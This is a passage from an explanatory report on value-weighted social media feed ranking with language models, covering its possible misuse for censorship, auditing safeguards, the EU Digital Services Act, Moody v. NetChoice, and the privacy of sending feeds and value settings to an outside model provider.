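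The formula works the same way whoever sets the weights. A government could order a platform to give lawfulness a weight of 1 and independent thought a weight of -1 in every feed. It could also leave the sliders in place and rewrite a definition, so that "societal security" includes loyalty to the ruling party. This kind of censorship is easier with language models than with keyword filters, because the models can recognise an idea in unfamiliar wording. Downranking is also harder to notice than deletion, since the posts remain online and the people who wrote them see only that fewer people respond. Bridging can be misused in the same way. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that technology for improving conflict can also make it worse, and reversing the sign of a bridging score would put the most divisive posts first.

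Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose two safeguards. Users could rerank posts privately on their own devices, and auditors could use value labels to detect which values a platform is promoting. Private reranking can't recover a post that the platform never sends. It is also difficult on phones because the big platforms' apps generally don't allow this kind of modification, as Kolluri and colleagues note. Auditors need a comparison, such as a newest-first feed for the same users, or they may mistake a change in what people write for a change in the ranking. They should also use a different model from the platform's, because an audit that uses the same model could miss that model's biases.

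As adopted in 2022, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to disclose the main criteria behind their recommendations, the relative importance of those criteria, and any options for changing them. A platform that ranked by equality would presumably have to disclose that. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling (using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's interests). The Act doesn't specify which values platforms should prefer. It also doesn't give users a right to a slider for equality, since a newest-first feed can satisfy the profiling rule.

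Bernstein and colleagues asked in 2023 whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech would let the US government influence these values at all. The Supreme Court partly answered this in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own content standards, but did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A platform that deliberately ranked posts by a value such as equality might therefore have a stronger claim to protection than one that ranked purely by clicks.

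### What an outside model learns

Alexandria sends the posts in a user's feed to the research team's server, which passes them to OpenAI's model for labelling. Kolluri and colleagues note that most of the posts are public, but acknowledge that people may not have agreed to share their feeds or values with another company. Even when the posts are public, the mix of accounts in a feed may identify the person reading it.

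The settings can be more sensitive than the posts. Someone who upranks salvation or downranks diversity strongly hints at their religion or politics. Alexandria's prompt lists only the values a user has activated, so OpenAI receives those values but not whether the user wants more or less of each. The Schwartz-based system has the advantage of a short, fixed list. Its prompt always requests all 19 labels and therefore reveals nothing about the user's weights.

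For their study, Kolluri and colleagues stored value settings and feeds in a secure database and replaced each user's X identifier with a hash, a code calculated from it. Anyone who knew the method could still identify users by calculating the codes for known accounts and looking for matches, unless the calculation also included a secret key.

Kolluri and colleagues suggest running a language model locally, which would keep the posts away from outside companies. But a model small enough for a home computer may label irony and other difficult posts less accurately. A platform could instead label each post once, send the labels with the posts, and let the user's browser apply the weights. The weights would never have to leave the device, but users would have to trust the platform's labels.

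Privacy can conflict with the limits on users' choices. A platform can't check that someone's feed stays within a population's bounds if it doesn't know what their browser shows them. The browser would have to apply the bounds, and a determined user could switch them off. Bridging in the style of Community Notes can also reduce privacy because it requires an estimate of each rater's viewpoint, which often amounts to a guess about their politics. The platform would then store a political profile even for a user who never adjusts a slider.
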